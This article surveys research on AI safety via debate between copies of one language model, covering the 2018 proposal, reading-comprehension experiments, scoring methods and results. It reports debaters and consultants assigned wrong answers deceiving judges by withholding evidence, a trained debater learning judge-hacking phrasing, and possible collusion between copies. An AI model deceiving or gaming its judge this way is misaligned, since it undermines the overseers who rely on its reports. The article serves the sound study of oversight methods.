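# Experiments on debate between copies of one language model

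## How a debate between copies works and how it is scored

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot answer alone. Two AI debaters argue about a question, usually for opposing answers. A judge who knows less than they do, either a human or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides who is right. In most experiments the debaters are copies of one model. They have the same weights (the numbers a network learns in training) and differ only in their prompt, their assigned role and the random sampling of their words. Debate is part of scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways to check AI systems that still work when the systems know more than the people checking them.

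### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, described the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two players see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge reads everything and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The method relies on the claim that in debate it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a liar should lose to an opponent who exposes the lie. Irving and his colleagues therefore hoped that both players would tell the truth as convincingly as they could at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. They treated the claim as an empirical question to be tested in each setting.

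The idea that a copy makes a useful opponent came from the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a move by the Go program AlphaZero is good, but can ask another copy of AlphaZero for the best countermove, then for the reply to that, and so on until the game ends and anyone can count the score.

In another of their examples, one player, Alice, claims to know how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. She must also give the count for the lower half of the range, which commits her to a count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of these counts is false too, and her opponent, Bob, names that half. They repeat this until they disagree about a single number, and the judge has to test only that number. Irving and colleagues proved that if both players play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial-time computation can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of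 problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who only checks one player's answer and its supporting evidence can settle only problems in NP, a class that computer scientists believe is much smaller. Irving and colleagues called these results analogies, since nobody expects a trained network to play perfectly.

The proposal was to train a model by having it debate itself, with the judge's verdict as the reward. After training, developers can skip the debate and take the model's first answer. The two players should be equally strong, because a much stronger one might tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute, and using the same weights for both is an easy way to match them. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), a later theoretical paper, also has two models train by self-play. The models predict for themselves how a human would judge each step, and human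 raters answer only the judge's queries, so the amount of human judgement needed equals the number of those queries. Irving and colleagues worried that such training might cycle instead of settling down. Both players would learn honesty and forget how to expose lies because there were none to expose, and then whichever player started lying again would win.

Most of the experiments since then are more modest. Language models were too weak to debate in 2018, as Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* recounts, so the proposal came with only a toy experiment on images of handwritten digits. One player claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to a small classifier that acted as the judge. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels, while the honest player won 88.9% of the debates. A search algorithm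 with full access to the judge chose the players' pixels, so the players themselves were not trained.

Once language models could argue, researchers mostly tested debate by prompting already trained models and counting how often the judge answered correctly. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) describe their own tests of this kind as a proxy for training, and point out that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only when debaters have been trained to convergence on the judge's signal. A good score from prompted copies is therefore evidence that a debate can inform a judge, but much weaker evidence about what a model would learn from debating many thousands of times.

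### One question, from assignment to verdict

Testing debate properly would require a model that reasons better than its judge. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see, so that an advantage in knowledge substitutes for one in reasoning. Experiments usually do this with a hidden-text task, in which the debaters can read a whole text and the judge sees only the passages they quote.

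The texts usually come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of multiple-choice reading-comprehension questions about English passages of about 5,000 tokens on average (a token is a word or a piece of one). The question writers had read the whole passage. Annotators working under tight time limits could answer only half of the questions, while people without that pressure answered 93.5% correctly. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, built their debates on the dataset's science-fiction stories. They kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly but fewer than half of the readers limited to 45 seconds had answered correctly. They also cut the four options to two, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one.

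In an assigned-side debate, the experimenters give each copy an answer to defend, so one copy always defends a false one. The original 2018 game didn't require either player to lie, and both could defend the same answer. Irving and colleagues had also assigned answers in their digit experiment, reasoning that if an honest player beats every liar, a model trained to play optimally would become honest.

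In one debate published by Khan and colleagues, two copies argue about the role of a girl called Teena in the first two chapters of a story. Both answers describe her as Eddie's friend and neighbour, who goes on a hike with him. In the correct answer, they look for radioactive ore, find none and eat lunch, while in the wrong one Eddie teaches her all about isotopes on the way. Each copy receives the full story and one answer to defend. Their prompts are otherwise nearly identical and don't reveal which answer is correct. In each of three rounds, each copy writes private notes and then an argument of at most 150 words. The copies write simultaneously, so neither can respond to the other until the next round.

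In the opening round, the copy on the correct side quotes Eddie insisting that there must be uranium nearby and a line about a morning spent searching. Its opponent quotes Eddie explaining how scientists make elements radioactive inside an atomic pile. A judge who saw only the opponent's argument might well accept it. In round two, the first copy replies that the explanation comes from a dinner conversation long after the hike, and quotes Teena's mother asking what a radioisotope is. The opponent offers more of Eddie's physics but no evidence that he discussed it on the hike, and by the last round it argues that the timing matters less than Teena's "ongoing learning experience". The human judge concludes that the isotope talk seems to have happened at dinner, and chooses the correct answer with 85% confidence.

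A program searches the story for each quote, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marks the quote as verified if it finds an exact match. The judge is instructed to trust only verified quotes. Without this check, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, the debater defending the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer is true.

The check confirms only that the quoted words occur in the story. In another debate, about what a man named Paul is doing in Tangier, one copy attributed the narrator's genuine line about scouting for thrill-seeking tourists to Paul. The other copy objected but kept repeating the same quote about Paul's research for a meat trust. In the next line of the story, Paul complains about the waste of good meat, which makes it fairly clear who is who, but neither copy quoted it. The judge picked the wrong answer, with 55% confidence.

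### What the debates are compared with

A judge's accuracy is hard to interpret without a comparison. In the no-help baseline, the judge sees only the question and the two options. On a hidden-text task, its accuracy should then be close to chance, unless the wording reveals the answer or the judge already knows the story. Experimenters can also let the judge read the whole text, which gives a rough upper limit on accuracy.

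In consultancy, a single model, the consultant, argues for one assigned answer with no opponent, and the judge (or a model standing in for the judge) asks it questions between rounds. Khan and colleagues allowed consultants 300 words per round, twice a debater's limit, so that the judge reads about as much in either format. They measured the judge's accuracy both when the consultant was assigned the correct answer and when it was assigned the wrong one, then averaged the two, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%.

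When Khan and colleagues read the consultancies that had misled human judges, the most common problem was that the judge could not get the decisive passage from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the opposing debater has a reason to quote that passage. Kenton and colleagues compare consultancy to a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the human cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They also concede that it is probably an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. The no-help baseline is a better test of whether the debate added anything, though results against it differ between hidden-text tasks and tasks where the judge sees everything the debaters see.

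### Win rate, Elo rating and judge accuracy

Khan and colleagues write a match as (D1, D2, J), meaning two debaters and a judge. The win rate of D1 is the share of questions on which J picks the answer that D1 defends. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so they run every match again with the sides swapped and average the two win rates. (They separately swap the order in which a model judge sees the answers, because model judges tend to favour one position on the page.)

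An Elo rating, borrowed from chess, condenses many win rates into one number per debater. The ratings E1 and E2 should satisfy, as nearly as possible,

win rate of D1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((E2 − E1)/400)).

Only differences between Elo ratings matter, so one debater's rating can be set to zero. Khan and colleagues chose Claude 2.1. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16, which samples sixteen arguments and keeps the one a scoring model rates most persuasive, had a rating of 141. The judge should therefore side with GPT-4-Turbo in about 69% of its debates against Claude 2.1, since 1/(1 + 10^(−141/400)) ≈ 0.69. Both the win rate and the Elo rating can be calculated without knowing the correct answers.

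These ratings come from cross-play debates, in which different models, or different training checkpoints of one model, argue against each other. Khan and colleagues used the term a little more loosely. Their tournament also matched GPT-4-Turbo with itself under different best-of-N settings, so some opponents shared weights. A self-play debate is one between copies of the same model. It need not change the weights, unlike the self-play training in the 2018 proposal, where the verdicts are used to update them.

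For a self-play debate the averaged win rate is useless. The two ratings are equal, the exponent is zero, and the formula gives one half whether the judge is right on every question or on none. What matters is judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the verdict matches the known correct answer, and Khan and colleagues define it as

a(D, J) = a(D, D, J).

A debater's standard accuracy score is the judge's accuracy when that debater argues against a copy of itself (self-play). Debates between different debaters (cross-play) show which are more persuasive. If accuracy rises with persuasiveness, the rise doesn't show whether shared weights helped, because both sides shared weights in every debate used to measure accuracy.

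Elo ratings can express the same quantity. Khan and colleagues also gave each debater one rating for defending the correct answer and another for defending the wrong one. When a model debates its own copy, both sides have the same general skill, so the expected result depends only on the gap between these two ratings. A gap of 100 points in favour of the correct side would imply a judge accuracy of about 64%.

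Accuracy can also be high because models trained to be honest sometimes concede when their assigned answer is wrong. If the copy on the wrong side always conceded, the judge would be right every time, and researchers would learn nothing about debates in which the model does not know the answer. This is partly why Khan and colleagues preferred QuALITY, whose wrong options are plausible enough to defend, and why they advise optimizing debaters for Elo rating rather than accuracy.

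### Equal skill, shared blind spots and collusion

Using copies can have three quite different effects, and much of the disagreement about these experiments turns on which one is at issue.

Debaters have equal skill when neither is stronger than the other, which can also be true of two unrelated models with the same Elo rating. A shared blind spot is an error that both copies make or miss because they have the same weights, so it can persist even when each is trying its hardest to win. Collusion happens when the two debaters act together for an outcome they both prefer, at the expense of the judge's accuracy, so it can occur even when both have recognised an error.

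Irving and colleagues wanted the two players to be equally skilled. They also hoped that imperfect players would sometimes miss arguments without meaning to mislead, which is roughly how a blind spot would look to the judge. They raised the problem of collusion when they considered rewarding both players for apparent honesty. The game would then no longer be zero-sum, and the players could agree on statements that sound consistent but are both lies. A zero-sum reward removes that incentive but cannot make either copy notice something that both overlook.

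A single transcript is rarely enough to tell which effect is present. In the Tangier debate, neither copy quoted the decisive line. The copy defending the wrong answer had no reason to quote it, and the copy defending the correct answer may simply have argued poorly.

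## The first experiments with model debaters in 2023

Two 2022 studies with human writers found no benefit from debate on QuALITY questions. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) showed judges one argument for each of two answers. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added counter-arguments. In both studies, judges did at least as well with selected quotes alone.

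### Human debaters and GPT-4 at New York University

A year later, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues at the same university got a positive result with a different format in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They recruited 19 people to act as both debaters and judges, including 12 undergraduates on the university's competitive debate team and six members of the research team.

The questions came from the hard subset of QuALITY, and the judge saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Michael and colleagues left out questions that readers had marked as answerable from a sentence or two, since a single quote could have settled those. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including at most 250 of quotation. A consultant, who argued alone, had twice the space. The two debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, then took turns responding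 to each other. After every round the judge commented, asked questions, gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue.

The judge's score for a session was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Judges do best under this rule by reporting what they really believe, and they lose heavily for confident mistakes. A judge who gives the correct answer a 5% chance scores below −4, while one who stops immediately at 50% scores −1.

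In half of the conditions, OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or the human consultant, but the judges were always human. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4 argued against each other. Each copy's prompt contained the story, the rules, its assigned answer and two earlier sessions as examples.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quoted characters per round (limit 500) |
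|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |

With human debaters, judges were right ten percentage points more often in debates than in consultancies. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after adjusting for which judge decided each case). The conditions also started at different times, so the mix of participants changed during the study. Human debates began in February 2023, but the researchers developed consultancy only in June and added GPT-4 in July.

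One of the published questions asks why a Russian spy named Pashkov sells small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. The debater on the wrong side opened by quoting a line in which Pashkov favours "any disturbance close to the United States", and the judge's probability for the correct answer fell from 50% to 30%. The other debater eventually quoted a later scene, in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' ammunition invoice in a stolen car for the authorities to find. The judge ended the debate 99% sure of the correct answer. In a consultancy on the same question, a human consultant defended the wrong answer, and the judge did not identify the correct one.

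In 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. Debates failed for other reasons. In 46% of the mistaken verdicts, the debater on the correct side had overlooked useful evidence in the story, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round, before either debater could rebut the other.

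Michael and colleagues give several reasons why their result differs from the earlier null results. Their debates had no fixed length, so a debater always had to expect another rebuttal, and the judge could ask questions. Their judges also relied much more on the debaters, because the judges in the 2022 studies could look through the story themselves for a limited time.

The two studies also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments add anything to well-chosen quotes, and found that the quotes helped but the arguments had no clear effect. Michael and colleagues tested whether two opposed debaters are better than one consultant, and had no condition in which judges saw only quotes. Both findings could be true if an opponent helps mainly by showing the judge the other side's evidence.

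### Why GPT-4's debates showed no advantage

Judges were no more accurate with GPT-4's debates than with its consultancies (78% against 80%), partly because GPT-4 debated poorly. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for humans. Judges also rated GPT-4 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with the other debater's arguments, and humans 2.5. A second debater helps the judge little if it doesn't engage with the first and brings little new evidence.

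GPT-4 was also bad at deceiving judges, which made consultancy unusually easy to judge. Human consultants assigned the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the correct one. Michael and colleagues suggest that a bad lie is a strong clue, while judges can remain unsure about an honest consultant. The judges learned to exploit this, and the tips they collected included asking GPT-4 to summarize the whole story or assess the other answer, because its replies often revealed that it was lying. This part of the experiment therefore lacked the skilled deceiver that debate is supposed to protect a judge from.

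Michael and colleagues think GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may account for some of this weakness, and concede that they may not have tuned its prompts enough. They conclude that as debaters become more skilled, debate improves (from 78% with GPT-4 to 84% with humans) while consultancy gets worse (from 80% to 74%). This is plausible and fits their analysis of the errors, but neither change is statistically significant by itself, and people differ from GPT-4 in more ways than skill.

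The samples were also small. If the sessions are treated as independent, the two-point gap between GPT-4's debates and consultancies has a 95% margin of error of about 12 or 13 points either way. The data are therefore barely consistent with an advantage for debate as large as the one found with humans. The experiment gives little evidence that debate between copies of GPT-4 helped, but doesn't rule it out.

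Michael and colleagues mention using an identical model on both sides as a way to remove differences in skill, but they never matched GPT-4 against a different model, so their results don't show what effect shared weights have.

### Anthropic trains the debaters and the judge

Ansh Radhakrishnan and his colleagues at Anthropic went on to train Claude 2, the company's model at the time, on 1,586 two-choice hidden-text questions from QuALITY and test it on 500 others (Radhakrishnan 2023, *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*).

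These debates had only one turn, because in earlier attempts at Anthropic the models had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. Each copy wrote its argument without seeing the other's, so it could only guess what the other side would write and try to answer it in advance.

In a published example, two copies debated whether a man called Dan flies a creature called Blote to a time machine factory or a prison. The copy defending the factory quoted Dan finding "Time, Incorporated" in a directory. The copy defending the prison, which is the correct answer, quoted a passage in which Dan looks for the place "where they do time" and their flying carrier passes through a barred door. It also tried to rebut the factory argument in advance. But the automatic quote check was rather strict and labelled the barred-door passage unverified, so a judge following the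 instructions would have discounted the best evidence in the debate.

Training the debaters worked as follows. The same model wrote one argument for answer A and one for answer B. The judge read both and produced a logit for each answer, which is the raw score that a network converts into a probability. If these logits are ℓ_A and ℓ_B, the rewards were

r_A = ℓ_A − ℓ_B and r_B = ℓ_B − ℓ_A.

The two copies' rewards added up to zero, as in the 2018 proposal, and reinforcement learning used both rewards to update the one set of weights. Radhakrishnan initially added a second reward from a preference model, a network that scores a response's general quality. This made the game no longer strictly zero-sum, since both copies could increase their rewards by writing text that the preference model rated higher. Later runs without the preference model gave qualitatively similar results.

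The debaters' reward did not depend on which answer was correct. The judge, which like the debaters started as a fine-tuned version of Claude 2, was trained by supervised learning to name the correct answer after reading the question, the options and both arguments. So the judge was probably about as capable as the debaters at first and lacked only the passage.

In early runs, the judge stayed fixed while the debaters trained. In a reply to a reader, Radhakrishnan recalls that the model learned to begin its argument for a wrong answer by granting that the correct one might appear right "at first glance", and then to claim that a closer look supported the wrong one. The judge favoured arguments in this form whatever the evidence. This is a mild case of judge hacking, in which a model learns to write text that sways the judge whether or not it is correct. The problem went away once the judge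 trained in parallel with the debaters.

Radhakrishnan also strengthened the debaters with best-of-N sampling, scoring each candidate argument by the judge's confidence in the debater's assigned answer. To save computation, the judge compared each candidate with a dummy opponent that only stated its answer. The debaters' Elo ratings rose with N and with reinforcement learning, and the two gains were additive. The rise with N is weak evidence of better arguing because the same judge selected the arguments and decided the debates. Radhakrishnan agreed with a reader that it was mainly a sanity check. He also read about 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them, and thought that training had improved the arguments and the choice of evidence.

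### Where the gain in accuracy came from

Accounts of this experiment seem to conflict. Bowman (2023), in his slides for *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, reports that judge accuracy rose from 73% to 78% during training while the debaters gained about 100 Elo points. He concludes that the overall system got better at finding the truth even as the dishonest debater became more effective. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, cite the same work as failing to show a significant increase in accuracy.

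The figures in Radhakrishnan's post explain the difference. He saved copies of the judge at three points in training and measured each copy's accuracy on the 500 test questions. As a baseline, he did the same for a "blind" judge, which trained on the same questions but never saw a debate.

| Training step | Judge who reads the debate | Blind judge | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 |
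| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 |

Bowman's 73% and 78% come from these numbers. Each accuracy in the second column is an average over all the debaters in the evaluation, each arguing against a copy of itself. Only the judge differs between rows, so the rise of 4.6 points comes from training the judge.

To measure the effect of training the debaters, one has to hold the judge fixed and compare weaker debaters with stronger ones. Radhakrishnan plotted accuracy against the debaters' Elo ratings for each of the three judges, hoping that accuracy would rise with the ratings. He writes that "we don't see any sort of strong effect here, unfortunately", and suspects that the models of the time were not capable enough. This is the result Arnesen and colleagues have in mind.

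A model can gain 100 Elo points as a debater without making the judge more accurate. When the trained model debates its own copy, both sides have improved, and the judge benefits only if the argument for the correct answer has improved more. Bowman's statement about the overall system is correct, but it doesn't show that better debaters made the judge more accurate.

The separation isn't perfect, because the judge learned from arguments written by debaters that were also improving, and some of its progress may have depended on their improvement. Checking this would require a run in which the judge trained on the arguments of a fixed debater, and Radhakrishnan reports none. He also gives no error bars and no figure for the slope of the lines, so debater training could have had a small effect in either direction.

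The blind judge scored about 67%, so reading a debate added about six points before training and eleven after it. The blind score was well above the 50% expected from guessing, whereas the human judges in Michael and colleagues' study started close to even odds on nearly every question. The wording of the options may have hinted at the right answers, or Claude 2 may already have known some of the texts. Michael and colleagues had warned that QuALITY's public-domain stories were probably in GPT-4's training data. The trained judge scored 77.7%, so it still got more than a fifth of the questions wrong. In the talk that went with the slides, Bowman called the absolute scores "still not great".

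Radhakrishnan also studied debates in which one debater was stronger. The judge's accuracy depended heavily on which side had the stronger debater, although the fully trained judge did better than earlier versions. This supports the 2018 proposal's case for matching the debaters' strength.

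## More persuasive debaters and more accurate judges in Khan et al. (2024)

Radhakrishnan had hoped that judge accuracy would rise with the debaters' Elo ratings, but found no strong effect among versions of Claude 2. Khan and colleagues, including Radhakrishnan, tested a much wider range of debaters and found that accuracy did rise with Elo. Their human judges were also clearly more accurate with two debating copies of a model than with a single consultant, an advantage that Michael and colleagues had not seen with GPT-4. All of these results come from questions about science-fiction stories hidden from the judge, and the team's few small tests without a hidden text mostly failed.

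### The debaters and best-of-16 sampling

The debates use the same format as the one about Teena's hike, with three rounds in which each copy writes at most 150 words, for a total of at most 900. The prompt suggests that each copy use its private notes in round one to work out what background the judge will need, in round two to find the biggest flaws in the opponent's argument, and in round three to work out a reply to the opponent's criticisms. Without such advice, the copies often repeated their own case and ignored the other side. Letting the copies write these notes raised the Elo ratings of both Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo considerably.

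The strongest debaters also use best-of-16 sampling. In each round GPT-4-Turbo writes sixteen candidate arguments for its assigned answer, and a program checks the quotes in each. Another instance of GPT-4-Turbo, which cannot see the story, reads every candidate beside a dummy reply, much like the one Radhakrishnan used. The candidate that enters the debate is

a* = the argument aᵢ with the highest log P(my answer | transcript so far, aᵢ, dummy reply),

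where P is the probability that this scoring model gives to the debater's answer. The dummy is necessary because the real opponent is writing at the same moment. The selection never uses the correct answer.

Khan and colleagues also discarded arguments shorter than 70 or longer than 150 words wherever they had enough valid ones. Model judges preferred longer arguments, and ratings rose with length when the researchers asked debaters for 100, 200 or 300 words. Without a limit, a debater could have raised its rating just by writing more.

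### Accuracy with model judges and human judges

With GPT-4-Turbo and best-of-16 sampling for both debaters and consultants, the accuracies were as follows.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge reads the full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Humans | 60% | 78% | 88% | not tested |

Khan and colleagues cite 89% as the accuracy of humans who have the full text, which is what Pang and colleagues' annotators scored on the dataset's hard questions. Khan and colleagues expect humans to score higher on the more strictly filtered questions in their own selection.

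The model judge's figures come from just 47 questions, which puts a 95% margin of error of about 12 points on the 76%. The six points between no help and consultancy could easily be chance, though the 22 points between consultancy and debate probably are not. The researchers repeated the comparison on 400 questions, and debate again beat both consultancy and no help. They express the benefit as the share of the possible improvement that a format achieves:

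performance gap recovered = (accuracy with the format − no-help accuracy) / (full-text accuracy − no-help accuracy).

On the 400 questions, debate recovered about 60% of the gap. The figures in the table give almost the same value for debate, (75.6 − 48)/(92.5 − 48) ≈ 62%, and only about 13% for consultancy.

For the human study, the researchers hired 30 people through the annotation company Pareto. The recruits trained for a week on 24 easier questions about magazine articles and saw the correct answers afterwards. They then judged 24 hard questions without feedback. The researchers dropped people who often disagreed with the other judges or explained their decisions poorly, which left 21. They did not select judges by accuracy because they wanted a method that would still work where nobody knows the answers. After five weeks of trial batches, these judges made 953 judgements on 47 test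 questions. The system generated a new transcript for each judgement, so two judges with the same question read different debates.

The study tested debate and consultancy, each in a static and an interactive version. In static debate, the judge read a finished transcript, and in interactive debate, the judge could comment or ask questions between rounds. In interactive consultancy, the human judge questioned the consultant, while in static consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions and the human only read the resulting transcript. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both the static (p = 0.001) and interactive (p = 0.048) versions. Overall, they were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies.

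These figures are a little less reliable than they look. The 953 judgements cover only 47 questions, so they are not all independent. The 60% for humans without help comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, which may have been easier or harder than the test batch.

The consultant's prompt also differs from the prompt for static debates by including a reminder that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". This could have made consultants more willing to mislead. It probably had little effect on human judges' accuracy, because they were just as accurate in interactive debates, where the prompt includes the same reminder, as in static ones.

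### Letting the judge ask questions did not help

Human judges were equally accurate in static and interactive debates. This surprised Khan and colleagues, since a judge who can ask questions can steer a debate towards whatever is still unclear. Michael and colleagues had suggested the judge's questions as one reason why debate worked in their study when it had failed in 2022, but the static debates show that debate can work without these questions. Interaction lowered the accuracy of model judges when GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions.

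The researchers read all 161 cases in which a human judge chose the wrong answer and labelled the causes, often more than one per case. In 67% of these cases, the copy defending the correct answer chose its quotes badly. In 26% it did not respond adequately to its opponent, and in 25% the judge misread the debate or overlooked important evidence. Questions from the judge are a weak remedy for badly chosen quotes, because a judge who has not read the story cannot ask for a passage they do not know exists.

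Letting the judge ask questions did not solve the main problem in consultancy either. In 74% of the mistaken verdicts, the consultant had withheld the key evidence. In one case, the judge had to decide why nobody in a small town knows a man called Haron Gorka. The correct answer is that he is an interstellar visitor, but the consultant had to argue that he was using a false name. It quoted a post office worker who had never heard of him and listed the other places where nobody knew him. The judge guessed the truth and asked whether Gorka might be using an alias because he came from another star. The consultant called this conceivable but returned to the townspeople who didn't know him. It misled the judge by never quoting a line in which a character mentions centuries of travel from a home near the star Canopus.

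Human judges' stated confidence was also informative. Discarding static-debate verdicts below 75% confidence leaves 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those is 94%. Combining several judgements of a question, weighted by confidence, gave accuracies between 95% and 98%. Khan and colleagues could not tell whether this averaged out the judges' mistakes or the debaters', because each judge had read a different transcript. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident as a judge. It sometimes reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, with more than 98% confidence both times.

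### From tournament ratings to judge accuracy

These comparisons use one strong debater. To find out what happens as debaters become more persuasive, the researchers proceeded in five steps.

1. They made 20 debaters out of four models: GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1, Claude 1.3 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Some used best-of-N sampling with N as high as 32. Others used critique-and-refinement, in which a critic model that has read the story comments on an argument and the debater rewrites it.
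2. The debaters met in a Swiss-style tournament, where each plays opponents with a similar record. There were 40 matches on 291 questions, and GPT-4-Turbo judged each match twice, with the sides swapped.
3. From the resulting 80 win rates they calculated each debater's Elo rating.
4. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 other questions, and GPT-4-Turbo judged again. This gave the judge accuracy for that debater.
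5. They plotted accuracy against rating.

A debater's rating in cross-play correlated strongly with how often the judge was right when that debater argued against its own copy. This result could not have come from fitting the correct answers, because neither the argument selection nor the overall ratings used them. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), a later study on QuALITY, uses the same two measures.

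Much of the spread in ratings comes from differences between the four models. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32 won 82% of the time against GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-8. But when versions of GPT-4-Turbo using best-of-8, best-of-16 and best-of-32 debated each other, every win rate was between 49% and 51%. The trend across all 20 debaters therefore shows mainly that a judge does better with more capable models. This is a weaker claim than saying that optimising any given model to win makes it help the judge more. Khan and colleagues also have some evidence for the stronger claim, because accuracy still rose with persuasiveness when they plotted only the best-of-N versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo.

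Radhakrishnan may have seen so little effect because his debaters, all versions of one model, covered a narrower range, though he also used a single round of debate and a different judge.

### Why optimisation helps in debate and hurts in consultancy

When a debater argues against a copy of itself, judge accuracy depends only on the gap between the debater's rating for defending correct answers and its rating for defending wrong ones. Suppose the gap is 100 points, which implies an accuracy of 64%. If best-of-N sampling adds 100 points to both ratings, accuracy stays at 64%. If it adds 150 points to the correct-answer rating and 50 to the wrong-answer rating, the average increase is still 100 points, but the gap grows to 200 and accuracy rises to 76%.

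In the tournament, debaters had higher ratings when they defended correct answers, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Khan and colleagues conclude that telling the truth is easier than lying in debates on QuALITY, as the 2018 proposal requires, and that the difference grows as debaters improve.

In consultancy, by contrast, consultants defending wrong answers became more persuasive relative to those defending correct ones as N increased, and judge accuracy fell. The researchers suggest that models trained on human feedback already argue well for correct answers and badly for wrong ones, so most of the room for improvement is in arguing for wrong answers.

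Part of the fall follows from the way consultancy is scored. Let p_C be the share of correct consultants that the judge believes, and p_W the share of wrong ones. Then

consultant's win rate = (p_C + p_W)/2

judge accuracy = (p_C + 1 − p_W)/2.

Since p_C cannot exceed 1, accuracy is at most 1.5 minus the win rate. If a consultant wins 80% of the time, the judge's accuracy is at most 70%, and if it always wins, accuracy is exactly 50%. The researchers used this last point when they fitted the trend line to their consultancy data. Debate has no such limit, because each win for one copy is a loss for the other.

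The arithmetic doesn't explain why the correct side gains more in debate. The scores of the sixteen candidates varied more when the debater was defending the wrong answer, so picking the best one might be expected to help the wrong side more, as it did in consultancy. But the scoring model compares each candidate with a dummy reply, while the opponent in a real debate can quote the story. An argument for a wrong answer may beat the dummy reply and then fail against a quote that contradicts it. This would account for both trends, though the experiment did not test it directly.

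### How much of the gap comes from an agreeable judge

GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy of 54% in consultancy is very low, and some of debate's 22-point lead probably comes from the judge's tendency to agree with whoever is speaking. Arnesen and colleagues later found that GPT-4-Turbo, used as a judge without further training, agreed with their consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. At that rate, the judge's accuracy can be at most 78% by the limit derived above, however good the consultant's evidence is. They fine-tuned their judge partly to remove this tendency.

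Khan and colleagues saw signs of the same problem when they extended consultancies to as many as six rounds. Accuracy rose because consultants defending wrong answers became less convincing, and the researchers think asking more questions made the model judge less deferential. Human judges defer less readily, and with them debate's lead over consultancy was ten points.

The effect also appears outside stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, judging claims about Covid-19 and climate, became much less accurate when a consultant argued confidently for the wrong side. Debate was more robust, but the verdicts still depended on who spoke first and how strong the debating models were.

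Comparing debate with the no-help baseline avoids this problem. Debate raised accuracy by 28 points over that baseline for both GPT-4-Turbo and the human judges, a large gain even if consultancy is a poor standard of comparison.

### GPT-4-Turbo as debater, selector and judge

In the main result with a model judge, GPT-4-Turbo wrote the arguments, chose among them and judged the debates. A model might prefer its own text, but such a preference would favour neither side when both debaters are copies of GPT-4-Turbo. It could have distorted the tournament, where different models debated each other, but Khan and colleagues found no clear sign of this. Claude 2.1 as judge also ranked five versions of GPT-4-Turbo above every version of Claude.

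The match between selector and judge did matter. The researchers repeated the selection with GPT-4-Base, a version of the model without the training that turns it into an assistant, and kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Accuracy fell and was less closely related to the ratings. This test has two flaws. The ratings came from the original tournament, though the debaters' arguments had changed. GPT-4-Base also strongly favoured one position on the page, so it may simply have been a poor selector.

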